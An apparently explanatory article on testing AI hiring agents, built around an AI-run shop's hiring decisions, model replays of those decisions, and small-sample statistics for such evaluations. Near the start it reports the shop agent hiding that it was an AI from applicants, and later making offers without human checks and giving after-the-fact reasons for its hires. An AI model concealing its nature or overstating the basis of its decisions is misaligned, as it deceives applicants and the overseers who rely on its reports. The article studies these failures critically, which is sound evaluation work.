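The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some applicants a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. According to RetailWire, Luna did most of the talking. Luna didn't mention that it was an AI unless someone asked, on the grounds that saying so would "likely deter good applicants".

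Luna rejected some computer science students for lacking retail experience. They had applied out of curiosity about the project, and a human manager might also have rejected them, expecting them to leave once the novelty wore off. But inexperience alone is a weak reason to reject someone, because years of experience predict performance poorly.

Luna was less selective after the interviews. RetailWire reports that it offered jobs to about half of the applicants, which must mean half of those it interviewed. That is about ten offers for two or three jobs, so most of them can't have led to a hire. When an agent makes this many offers, who gets hired depends partly on which applicants accept. If the interviews had a validity of 0.42, as good structured interviews do, the two top scorers out of 20 would be expected to perform 0.69 standard deviations better than the average interviewee. Two people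 picked at random from the top ten would be expected to perform only 0.32 standard deviations better.

Luna explained the two hires in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, by writing that "they're great at what they do". This describes their work after they started, which Luna couldn't have known about when it made the offers.

The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model that ran the shop, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right if Andon Labs upgraded Luna between spring and August. In that case, one model made the first hires and another assessed the later applicant, so the two episodes are weak evidence about any single model's judgement.

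### A replacement with warning signs

In the summer, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though only after Andon Labs prompted it to look up its own attendance rules. The company announced the dismissal in mid-August, but LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) dates it to July.

Luna then looked for a replacement. It recommended hiring an applicant who had held more than 15 jobs, sent a disorganised résumé, and missed the first interview. Andon Labs replayed this decision with seven models. TechFeed, a Japanese site, gives the results in its summary of a report by the technology news site The Decoder.

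| Situation | Result in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| The application as Luna first assessed it | 21 recommended hiring |
| Andon Labs adds a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | 18 recommended checking references first |
| No referee can be reached, and the applicant works a paid trial shift | 17 recommended hiring |

The models praised the long list of jobs as broad experience. In the real hiring process, Luna failed to reach any of the listed referees, arranged the trial shift anyway, and then again recommended hiring the applicant. The applicant was rejected only because Andon Labs finally required at least one reference before any hire.

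A preference for experience could explain both this recommendation and the rejection of the students. An agent that mostly looks for experience would reject a bright student who had none and accept someone who had held 15 jobs, without checking why so many of them had ended.

### What a replay can and cannot isolate

Because every model gets the same file, any difference between their decisions comes from the models or from chance. A planted profile has this advantage too, but a replay also keeps the messy details of a real application. It is also easy to add other models to a replay. When someone on the social network X predicted that GPT-4o, an older model, would not have dismissed the employee who was late, Andon Labs ran that decision with GPT-4o, and it chose dismissal in only 20% of runs.

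The seven models disagreed about the dismissal. Four recommended it in all three runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. These replays can therefore show differences between models, so the agreement on hiring isn't just a product of the method. The models could also recommend against a person, at least when the file showed repeated breaches of a written rule.

But a replay tests only the decision, not the interview. All seven models had to rely on what Luna had found out and couldn't ask the applicant about the 15 jobs. A good interviewer might have learned that most were seasonal, or that several had ended in dismissal. To compare models as interviewers, a tester would still need pretend applicants.

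The later stages also follow Luna's choices. The last count is again out of 21, so any model that would have refused to arrange a trial shift without references apparently still had to judge the applicant after one. The further a replay runs past the first decision, the less it resembles what each model would have done on its own.

The totals also don't show which models differed from the rest. In three runs, the model did not ask for references after the reminder. If all three runs came from one model, an employer using that model would have a serious problem, while the other six would look reliable. If they came from three different models, each of those models sometimes skips the check. Each model had only three runs, so the four runs in which the model didn't recommend hiring at the last stage must have come from at least two models. Testers should report the counts for each model separately.

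Andon Labs also chose which case to replay, and it benefits from surprising results. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose except to market the company. A founder told Good Morning America that the aim was to measure the ways such agents go wrong. That is a good reason to run the shop, but it also gives the company a reason to publish odd cases. The counts may well be accurate, but 21 runs on one unusual applicant can't show how models treat applicants in general. An employer could learn more by replaying a random sample of its past decisions.

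### The missing strong applicant

Andon Labs didn't replay a strong applicant for comparison, so we can't know whether the models were lenient or couldn't tell good applicants from bad ones.

Suppose two models score applicants out of 10 and accept anyone who gets at least 5. One is lenient and gives a strong applicant 9 and this applicant 6. The other is undiscerning and gives both 7. Both models accept this applicant every time, so replaying this file alone doesn't reveal the difference between the models.

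The difference matters because only the lenient model is easy to fix. If the employer raises the pass mark to 8, the lenient model accepts only the strong applicant, while the undiscerning model rejects both. Asking each model to choose between the two applicants would also distinguish the models, since the lenient model would pick the strong applicant and the undiscerning model would have to guess.

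Other behaviour by Andon Labs' agents suggests leniency. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, the agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for leave and let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning. But The Next Web reports that Luna had issued several warnings. Granting leave is also different from choosing staff, and many of the requests may have been reasonable.

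A tester could create the missing comparison from the same file by tidying the résumé, cutting the list of jobs to four, and having the applicant turn up to the first interview. Making these changes separately and in every combination gives eight versions, including the original. Running each version three times with each of the seven models would take 168 runs and show whether any of the warning signs affected the decision. Adding an applicant whom nobody should hire, such as one who admits to stealing from the last shop they worked at, would also help check whether the models reject anyone at all.

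The same approach could test for bias. The business magazine Success reports that Luna set female employees' pay $2 an hour lower than a male hire's. With so few employees, the gap could reflect experience, negotiation or chance as easily as gender. Researchers could replay each pay decision with only the employee's gender changed, as in a correspondence test.

### Would hiring this applicant have been a mistake?

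Nobody knows whether the applicant would have done the job well, because they never took it. Someone can accumulate 15 jobs through temporary work, and a disordered résumé is little evidence of how a person would serve customers. The missed interview is more worrying because the shop had just lost an employee over punctuality, but the applicant may have had a good reason.

The trial shift also makes the final recommendations easier to defend. Watching someone work in the shop is a sensible way to judge a shop assistant, and might reveal more than a polite former manager would. But a single shift is weak evidence of punctuality. The dismissed employee was on time for 6 of 23 shifts, or 26%. Suppose a reliable worker is on time for 95% of shifts, and the applicant seems equally likely to be either kind of worker. One punctual shift raises the chance that the applicant is reliable from 50% to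 78%, because

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.26) = 0.78

Three punctual shifts would raise it to 98%, if lateness is independent from day to day. Even then, 98% is too optimistic, because people try harder when they know they are on trial.

An employer with no one to cover its shifts might reasonably take the risk, particularly if it could quickly dismiss the person. But Luna had let an employee arrive late repeatedly before acting, and an agent that is slow to dismiss people should be more careful about whom it hires.

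No human manager independently judged the same file. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thinks a human manager would have dismissed the late employee much sooner, but that was a different decision. The people who insisted on a reference had just dealt with a bad hire, which may have made them unusually cautious. Andon Labs could send the file to ten experienced shop managers at little cost. The models' answer would look ordinary if eight of them would hire the applicant, but seriously concerning if none would.

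### Checks that depended on a human

The case tests procedure better than judgement, because an agent should check references whether or not the applicant turns out to be good. Apparently none of the 21 runs made hiring conditional on references at first, but 18 did after the reminder. Most of the models could therefore recognise the need for references, but did not raise it unprompted.

The reminder of a recent bad hire might also have hinted that the employer was worried, and a model may respond to that by recommending whatever sounds cautious. A tester could check this by replacing it with a reminder about something irrelevant, such as a late delivery. If just as many runs then included a request for references, the details of the bad hire would have made no difference.

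Even after the reminder, failing to reach a referee rarely changed the outcome. The 17 runs that recommended hiring weren't necessarily ignoring the missing references, because the trial shift had added new information by then. To tell whether they were, a tester would have to replay the file with no referee reachable and no trial shift.

Luna rejected students and offered people jobs without asking anyone, and according to its own post, it also ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards by itself. The Next Web's claim that every consequential decision Luna has made followed a human prompt therefore seems too strong. In hiring, Luna readily took the steps that led towards an offer, but not the reference check that might have prevented one. The café's agent may work the same way. Fortune's account of how it hired a barista mentions adverts, résumé screening, phone interviews and offers but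 not references, though a short news story could easily leave them out.

The simplest fix for an employer is to have the software block any offer until a referee has replied. This rule would have stopped this hire at the start. It would also shut out good applicants whose former managers never reply, so a person would need to handle exceptions. A test of the agent should include runs without the rule or any reminders, and record which checks the agent makes unprompted.

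## What a handful of trials can establish

Suppose an employer runs an AI agent three times on one application, and it recommends hiring every time. An agent that always recommends this applicant would produce that result, but one that recommends the applicant in only half of its runs would also produce it one time in eight. The employer can't tell from three runs which kind of agent it has, but it can rule out some recommendation rates by calculating a confidence interval.

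### The range that fits three out of three

Let p be the share of runs in which the agent would recommend hiring if the employer ran it forever. If the runs are independent, the chance of three recommendations in a row is p³. The exact 95% interval leaves out every value of p that would produce a result this high less than 2.5% of the time, so its lower limit solves

p³ = 0.025

which gives p = 0.29. The upper limit is 100%, because an agent that always recommends hiring is bound to score three out of three. For n recommendations in n runs, the lower limit is 0.025 to the power 1/n.

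| Recommendations | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 18 of 21 | 64% to 97% |
| 21 of 21 | 84% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

Mixed results take more arithmetic, which a spreadsheet can do. For 18 recommendations in 21 runs, the lower limit is BETA.INV(0.025, 18, 4), where 4 is the number of other runs plus one. The upper limit is BETA.INV(0.975, 19, 3), where 19 is the number of recommendations plus one and 3 is the number of other runs.

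The 95% describes the method. If testers used it in many experiments, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

### The dispute over normal approximations

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula. It takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. This approximation breaks down in small samples. If the agent accepts an applicant in three out of three runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if three runs had proved that the agent never rejects this applicant. With 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

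*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) replied that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of questions. In its simulations of 100-question tests with known true scores, these 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

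The two sides disagree less than the second title suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for thousands of questions, and Miller's example requires about 1,000. Hiring tests rarely come near that size, so the warning applies to them.

There is less agreement about the replacement. For three out of three, the main candidates give these intervals:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
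| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 44% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 40% to 99% |
| Exact | 29% to 100% |

The exact method produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are wider. The Wilson method pulls the estimate towards 50%, and its intervals contain the true rate close to 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and consider the exact one too cautious. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) finds both the Wilson and exact methods reasonable. A shortcut that adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the simple formula is also reasonable.

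*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for single rates, but its accompanying software doesn't report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. That seems a sensible default, although an exact interval from three runs at least shows how little they establish. With 21 successes in 21 runs, the choice of interval hardly matters, since the lower limit is 85% with Wilson and 84% with the exact method.

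### Twenty-one runs on one applicant

All these intervals depend on the runs being independent. The runs in Andon Labs' replays weren't, because seven models assessed the same applicant three times each. If something in that applicant's file makes a long list of jobs look like broad experience, it can do so in every run. More runs would then show how consistently the models treat that file, but little about how they judge applicants in general.

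The *design effect* measures the loss of information. If a tester makes m runs on each applicant, and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same applicant, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each decision has variance v, the average of m independent decisions has variance v/m. When decisions are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different runs adds ρv to the variance of the sum, and dividing the total by m² gives v/m multiplied by the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect therefore gives the number of independent applicants that would provide the same information.

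Suppose ρ, the correlation between runs on the same applicant, is 0.8. If a model accepts half of all applicants, two runs on the same applicant then agree 90% of the time. With m = 21 runs per applicant, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.8 = 17, so 21 runs on one applicant give as much information as single runs on 21/17, or about 1.2, applicants.

| Correlation between runs, ρ | Design effect for 21 runs | Applicants' worth of information |
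|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 21 | 1 |

Replacing 21 with 1.2 in the exact formula lowers the bottom of the interval from 84% to roughly 5%. So 21 recommendations out of 21 are compatible with a model that would recommend almost any such applicant and with one that would turn most of them down. More runs on the same applicant wouldn't help much, because with ρ = 0.8 even a million runs are equivalent to only 1/0.8, or 1.25, applicants.

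The 0.8 is only an illustration. Andon Labs' runs can't supply the real value of ρ, because estimating it means comparing the variation between applicants with the variation between runs, and there was only one applicant. In other fields, ρ varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between maths problems written from the same template, but only about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project. An agent's results may also vary a lot between identical runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 53.9% of the variation in agents' scores came from repeating the same set-up.

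Qiu also checked the formula against real results. A score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but on fresh problems it grew by a factor of 3.5. Most of the gap arose because the test with 100 templates used a large share of those available, which made it unusually precise. A version of the formula that allowed for this was almost exactly right.

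Researchers often ignore this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so their intervals should be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, the intervals for individual models became about four times as wide when the analysis accounted for trials that shared a prompt.

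### Runs, applicants, jobs and models

The same test can be large or very small depending on what is counted. Before calculating an interval, the tester has to decide what kind of thing the conclusion is about and count those things.

| Unit | What more of them would show | Number in Andon Labs' replay |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | How consistently a model treats one file | 3 per model |
| Applicants | How a model judges people who apply for this job | 1 |
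| Jobs | Whether the result holds for other vacancies | 1 |
| Models | Whether models in general behave this way | 7 |

If the seven models were a random sample of all models, the exact interval for seven out of seven would run from 59% to 100%. So the replay supports the claim that most models would recommend this particular applicant. Even this overstates the evidence, because Andon Labs didn't choose the models at random, and models trained on similar text probably make some of the same mistakes.

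*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, draws a similar distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. A hotel that tests an agent on ten invented applicants wants to know its generalized accuracy, because the real applicants will be different people. According to NIST's announcement of the report, two models can differ clearly on the fixed test even when there is only weak evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

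*Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports 30 runs for each combination of model and condition, all on one written scenario, and warns that the intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two systems each attempted five tasks three times. The analysis averages the three attempts at each task, which gives five comparisons rather than fifteen. A tester who interviews five pretend applicants three times each should likewise average the interviews for each applicant and count five results.

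Repeated runs still help when a model is erratic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by coding agents and found that a score based on one run per task could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. But that example assumes that the correlation between runs is only about a third. With a correlation of 0.8, increasing the runs per applicant from three to 21 shrinks the margin of error by 3%, while doubling the number of applicants shrinks it by 29%.

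### Five right answers by luck

A model that picks at random between two candidates gets five pairs in a row right with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A perfect score is therefore encouraging if the tester tried only one model. If the tester tried ten models and all of them were guessing, the chance of at least one perfect score is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27%.

Ten pairs are much better than five. A guesser gets at least nine of ten right about 1% of the time, and at least eight right 5.5% of the time. These figures apply only if the ten pairs are different. If the tester shows one pair ten times, a model with a fixed but arbitrary preference gets all ten right half the time.

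### How many cases a test needs

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. Testers usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. Suppose a model sees equally qualified pairs of one man and one woman and picks the woman with probability p. The number of pairs needed to detect this preference is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

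The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each multiplies the standard deviation of a single choice. The 1.96 multiplies 0.5, the value for a model with no preference, and the 0.84 multiplies √(p(1 − p)), the value for the biased model. For a 60:40 preference, the numerator is (0.980 + 0.412)² = 1.94, and dividing by 0.1² gives 194 pairs. Detecting a 55:45 preference requires about 780 pairs, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample. Detecting the 56.9% preference for women that Rozado measured would require about 410.

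A test with 20 pairs would detect a 60:40 preference about 13% of the time, so an employer who runs one and finds "no significant bias" has learned very little.

These numbers count only the pairs on which the model makes a choice. The model should abstain on more than half of the pairs, and if it abstains on even half, the tester needs twice as many.

Comparing how often a system selects applicants from two groups takes many more cases when few applicants succeed. With selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is

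n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 10% and 8%, this is 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 applicants per group. The gap is large enough to matter, since the lower rate is four-fifths of the higher, the ratio American regulators use as a warning threshold. Few employers get 6,400 applicants for one job, so this kind of comparison mostly suits vendors and very large firms.

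Estimating a single rate takes fewer cases. Anglin calculates that estimating a true rate of 90% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 40 cases, and to within five points about 145. For a hit rate, only the sound applicants count towards the total.

### Using the same applicants twice

Testers can often avoid these large numbers by giving both conditions the same applicants. This removes the variation that comes from some applicants being harder to judge than others.

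Suppose two models each judge the same 100 planted pairs. Model A is right on 85 and Model B on 75.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 73 | 12 |
| **A wrong** | 2 | 13 |

The models did equally well on 86 of the 100 pairs, so those pairs don't show which is better. Of the other 14, A won 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only 1.3% of the time, as with 14 tosses of a fair coin. This is the exact McNemar test. If the tester ignores the matching, the ten-point difference has an interval from about −1 to 21 points, so it might be chance. Reliably detecting such a difference would take about 110 shared pairs, compared with 250 separate pairs for each model.

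A name-swap test reduces the required sample even more. Suppose a model accepts 7% of résumés under both names, 3% only under a man's name, and 1% only under a woman's. The selection rates are again 10% and 8%. Because each résumé appears under both names, about 780 résumés are enough to detect this difference, whereas separate groups would need 3,200 each.

Specialists also disagree about how to calculate intervals around paired differences. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for small samples. Arawjo found in simulations that Bonett and Price's older, simpler method had fewer serious failures, and that the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items. Both reject the popular bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, because it produces intervals that are too narrow in small samples.

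### Many comparisons, and choices made afterwards

A tester who compares several groups across several jobs is likely to find a "significant" difference by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no bias, the probability of at least one such result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. Detecting a 60:40 preference then takes about 370 pairs per comparison instead of 194.

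The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when comparisons overlap, as they do when every model judges the same applicants. Arawjo recommends less strict corrections for such cases. Some correction is often needed, because eight models with five prompts each allow 780 possible comparisons, and about 39 of them would look significant by chance alone. A large enough pattern needs no correction. For example, Rozado found significant gaps in 69 of 70 occupations, where chance would produce three or four.

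Readers can't easily correct for choices that a tester doesn't report. Suppose an agent misses any given flaw 10% of the time. A tester tries 15 different flaws once each, finds one that the agent misses, and publishes that example. The tester had a 79% chance of finding at least one miss. Readers who see only the published case may conclude that the agent can't detect that flaw, even though it would catch the flaw nine times out of ten.

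Vendors can make the opposite mistake. If five prompts all have a true correct-choice rate of 80%, and a vendor tests each on its own set of 20 pairs, the best of the five will score 90% on average. The extra ten points are luck, so a customer who uses the winning prompt should expect 80%.

In both cases, the solution is to repeat the chosen test on applicants who are really new. Qiu first split a set of maths problems into two parts by template, and later found that most of the original questions behind the first part also appeared in the second, in easier or harder versions. All versions of a base résumé should therefore stay together, either in the trial set or in the final test.

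### What a small trial is good for

One clear failure refutes a claim that failures never happen. If a vendor promises that its agent always contacts a referee before making an offer, a single offer made without contacting one disproves the claim, however the tester found the case. A small trial can also cast doubt on a claimed rate. If an agent skipped references only 1% of the time, the chance of seeing it do so at least once in three independent runs would be about 3%. This calculation holds only if the tester picked the runs in advance.

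Small trials can also detect very large effects. In Andon Labs' replay, requests for references rose from apparently none to 18 in 21 runs after the reminder. No matter how the three exceptions were spread out, at least six of the seven models changed their advice in most of their runs. If the reminder made no difference, six models would all move in the same direction only 1 time in 32. So the reminder very probably mattered for this file, though the result might differ for another applicant's file.

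A clean record is much weaker evidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 20 clean trials, the failure rate could still be about 15%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, each with a different applicant if the claim is about applicants in general.

### A plan for a modest test

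Suppose the hotel that needs a night receptionist wants to know whether an agent can run its interviews. One person could organise the following test in a few weeks.

1. **Set the pass marks.** The hotel will use the agent only if the exact interval for its hit rate lies entirely above 70% and the one for its false-alarm rate lies entirely below 50%.
2. **Write 60 applicants.** Thirty are sound and 30 have a flaw that breaks a stated requirement. There are five kinds of flaw, with six applicants for each. All 60 have different work histories.
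3. **Fix the prompt.** The hotel tries out the prompt on ten other applicants, makes any changes, and then leaves it alone.
4. **Interview everyone twice.** The first interview counts towards the pass marks. The second shows how consistent the agent is. If ρ is 0.8, leaving the second interviews out of the score costs only about 5% in precision.
5. **Read the transcripts.** Two people separately judge whether the agent found each flaw. At ten minutes per transcript, the 60 interviews with flawed applicants take each reader ten hours.
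6. **Test for a preference by gender.** The agent chooses between 200 pairs of equally qualified résumés, each with one man's name and one woman's name. The woman comes first in half of them.

The hotel could have a language model mark the transcripts, but people should still mark a random sample to correct the model's scores. Arawjo found that even when a model agrees closely with people, its scores can show differences that don't exist.

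Suppose the agent accepts 27 of the 30 sound applicants and 9 of the 30 flawed ones. The exact intervals are 73% to 98% for the hit rate and 15% to 49% for the false-alarm rate, so the agent passes, but only narrowly. Accepting one more flawed applicant would have raised the upper limit to 53%. The hotel can be confident that the agent tells sound applicants from flawed ones, but it doesn't know whether the agent would accept one flawed applicant in six or almost one in two. With only six applicants for each kind of flaw, it also can't rank the flaws by how often the agent misses them. But if the agent accepted all six applicants with the same flaw, a new test would be worthwhile.

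The agent accepted 36 people in the first round. If it contacted a referee for all of them, then by the rule of three it skips this check at most about 8% of the time.

Suppose that in the gender test the agent never abstains and picks the woman in 112 of the 200 pairs. That is 56%, with an interval from 49% to 63%. The result is compatible with both no preference and a preference stronger than 60:40, so the hotel should run several hundred more pairs before calling the agent fair. It should also decide on that number in advance, because a tester who keeps checking and stops at the first significant result will flag a fair agent as biased far more than 5% of the time.

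A hotel chain that wants to use the agent for six different jobs could write ten applicants for each. If results for the same job have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 60 applicants provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. The chain's estimate is less precise than the single hotel's, but it covers housekeepers and cooks as well as receptionists.

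## Comparing AI choices with those of human recruiters

A hotel that tests an agent with made-up applicants can decide in advance whom the agent should accept. The right choice among real applicants isn't known, so testers often compare a model's choices with those of recruiters who read the same applications. This shows whether the model chooses as people do, but not whether its choices are better or worse than theirs.

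### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of applicants on whom two judges make the same decision. Suppose a recruiter and a model each invite 20 of 100 applicants to interview.

| | Recruiter invites | Recruiter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model invites** | 10 | 10 |
| **Model rejects** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. That sounds good, but a model that rejected everyone would also agree with this recruiter on 80.

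Cohen's kappa corrects for this by allowing for the agreement that chance would produce. If p is the observed agreement and c is the chance agreement, then

κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Two judges who each invited 20% of applicants at random would both invite 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them and both reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so c, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A model that rejects everyone also scores 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more judges.

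Kappa depends on what share of applicants the recruiter and the model each invite. If each invited half of the applicants and they agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.60. On a rating scale, unweighted kappa also treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as equal to one between 1 and 5.

When judges rank applicants, a tester can use Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between an applicant's two ranks and n is the number of applicants, the correlation is

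1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a recruiter ranks five applicants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model ranks the same people 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The two rankings differ by one place for four of the applicants, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. But if there is only one vacancy, the recruiter and the model would hire different people. A tester should therefore also report how often their top choices match.

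Rank correlation ignores how generously each judge scores, which is often an advantage. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) compared average scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini with those of three recruitment experts and found significant differences in every setting. But a model that gave every applicant ten points fewer than an expert would differ significantly from the expert and still rank the applicants in the same order.

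### How far people agree with each other

A model can't agree closely with several recruiters who disagree among themselves. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three annotators judged whether each of 61 candidates matched a job. All three agreed on only 25, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.167. This means that two annotators agreed on 61% of candidates on average, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

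Training human raters improves their agreement, but only to a limited extent. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. Even after several rounds of calibration, kappa between two experts was only 0.45 to 0.64. A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

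A model can agree with recruiters more often than they agree with each other, though matching their agreement rate is still a sensible target. Suppose that for each pair of candidates, every recruiter independently has an 80% chance of picking the one the profession usually favours. Two recruiters then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, while a model that always picks the favourite agrees with each of them on 80%. For scores, the model's highest possible correlation with human ratings is the square root of those ratings' reliability, as it is for validity. Given the reliability of 0.44 reported earlier for separate interviews, a model's scores could correlate at up to 0.66 with one interviewer's scores and up to 0.87 with the average of four interviewers' scores.

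A fair comparison also requires that people and models have the same information. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports that a model scored selection interviews about as reliably as human experts. But the experts had watched videos and the model had only text, so some disagreements may have come from expressions and gestures that the text left out.

Some researchers use language models in place of human recruiters. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) simulates recruiters' inconsistent judgements with three language models, whose verdicts differed on 39% of résumés. Human recruiters might disagree more or less often, or about different résumés.

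### A labour market Turing test in Ecuador

*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025, Inter-American Development Bank) compared recruiters with AI on the same pairs of applicants. It used choices that 277 freelance recruiters in Quito had made in 2020, when they thought they were testing a recruitment platform. Each recruiter chose between two invented applicants for each of ten vacancies, ranging from janitorial assistant to software developer.

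The two applicants had similar education, experience and age. In nine of the ten types of pair, one applicant was randomly assigned to a minority group (women, Venezuelan migrants, or gay or lesbian people). The tenth type, a placebo, had two straight Ecuadorian women. The ten types of pair and ten jobs gave 100 different choices, and 17 to 40 recruiters made each one.

Four teams of 277 AI recruiters, all running on GPT-4o mini, then judged the same pairs. The researchers scored how AI-like each judge's choices were and called this score *machina*. The table shows it in standard deviations from the average human.

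| Team | How it chose | Average machina score |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | With only the task instructions | 1.77 |
| Avatars | Impersonating a particular recruiter, from that person's background and test results | 1.53 |
| Clones | As Avatars, but seeing only the parts of each application that the recruiter had opened | 0.80 |
| Humans | As they normally would | 0 |
| Randomistas | At random | −0.30 |

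To calculate the score, the researchers first recorded which applicant most Robots chose in each pair. They called this set of choices "Skynet" and used it like the answer key to an exam. They then applied item response theory, a method for comparing people who have answered different questions. The probability that a judge picks the same applicant as Skynet is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(μ − β)))

Here μ is the judge's machina score, β is the score at which a judge matches Skynet half the time on that pair, and α measures how sharply the pair separates AI-like judges from others. If β is −1 and α is 0.4, the average recruiter matches Skynet 60% of the time and the average Robot does so 75% of the time.

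Asking the AI to impersonate a recruiter brought its choices only slightly closer to the recruiters' choices. Hiding the parts of each application that the recruiter hadn't opened had three times the effect. So much of the difference seems to come from how much of each application the AI and the recruiters read. If a test gives the AI the whole application and a recruiter only two minutes, the results partly reflect how much the recruiter had time to read.

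The recruiters' scores were closer to those of the Randomistas than to those of any other team. The best-fitting mixture was 89% Randomista and 11% Robot. The applicants were nearly equal, so there was usually no right choice, and resembling the Randomistas does not show that the recruiters chose badly. Abril and colleagues treat random choice as the fair standard for such pairs and warn against using Skynet's choices as one.

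A recruiter whose choices are neither random nor fair can still get the score expected from random choices. Suppose Skynet picks the migrant in half of the pairs that include one. A recruiter who never picks a migrant would match Skynet on half of those pairs, as a coin flip would be expected to. The score measures only agreement with the Robots, and they have an advantage because their own majority vote is treated as the correct answer.

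Each score also rests on just ten choices. The Randomistas all chose in the same way, yet their scores varied almost exactly as much as the recruiters' did, so luck could explain much of the variation among recruiters. That would be consistent with the recruiters' backgrounds, personalities and test results explaining only 9% of the variation. The researchers instead interpret the 9% as a sign that machina captures a new dimension of behaviour.

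Agreement also varied by job. A recruiter needed a higher machina score to match Skynet half the time on jobs that required a degree than on jobs such as warehouse assistant. A test on one kind of job may therefore not predict agreement on another.

### Real résumés rated by students and GPT-4

*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used 736 real résumés submitted for 20 openings in project management, accounting, sales and engineering. Eight trained students rated the résumés, with four students scoring each one from 1 to 5 on four criteria. GPT-4 Turbo scored the same résumés on the same scale.

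| Criterion | Correlation between people and model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Skills | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Certifications | 0.34 | 0.04 |

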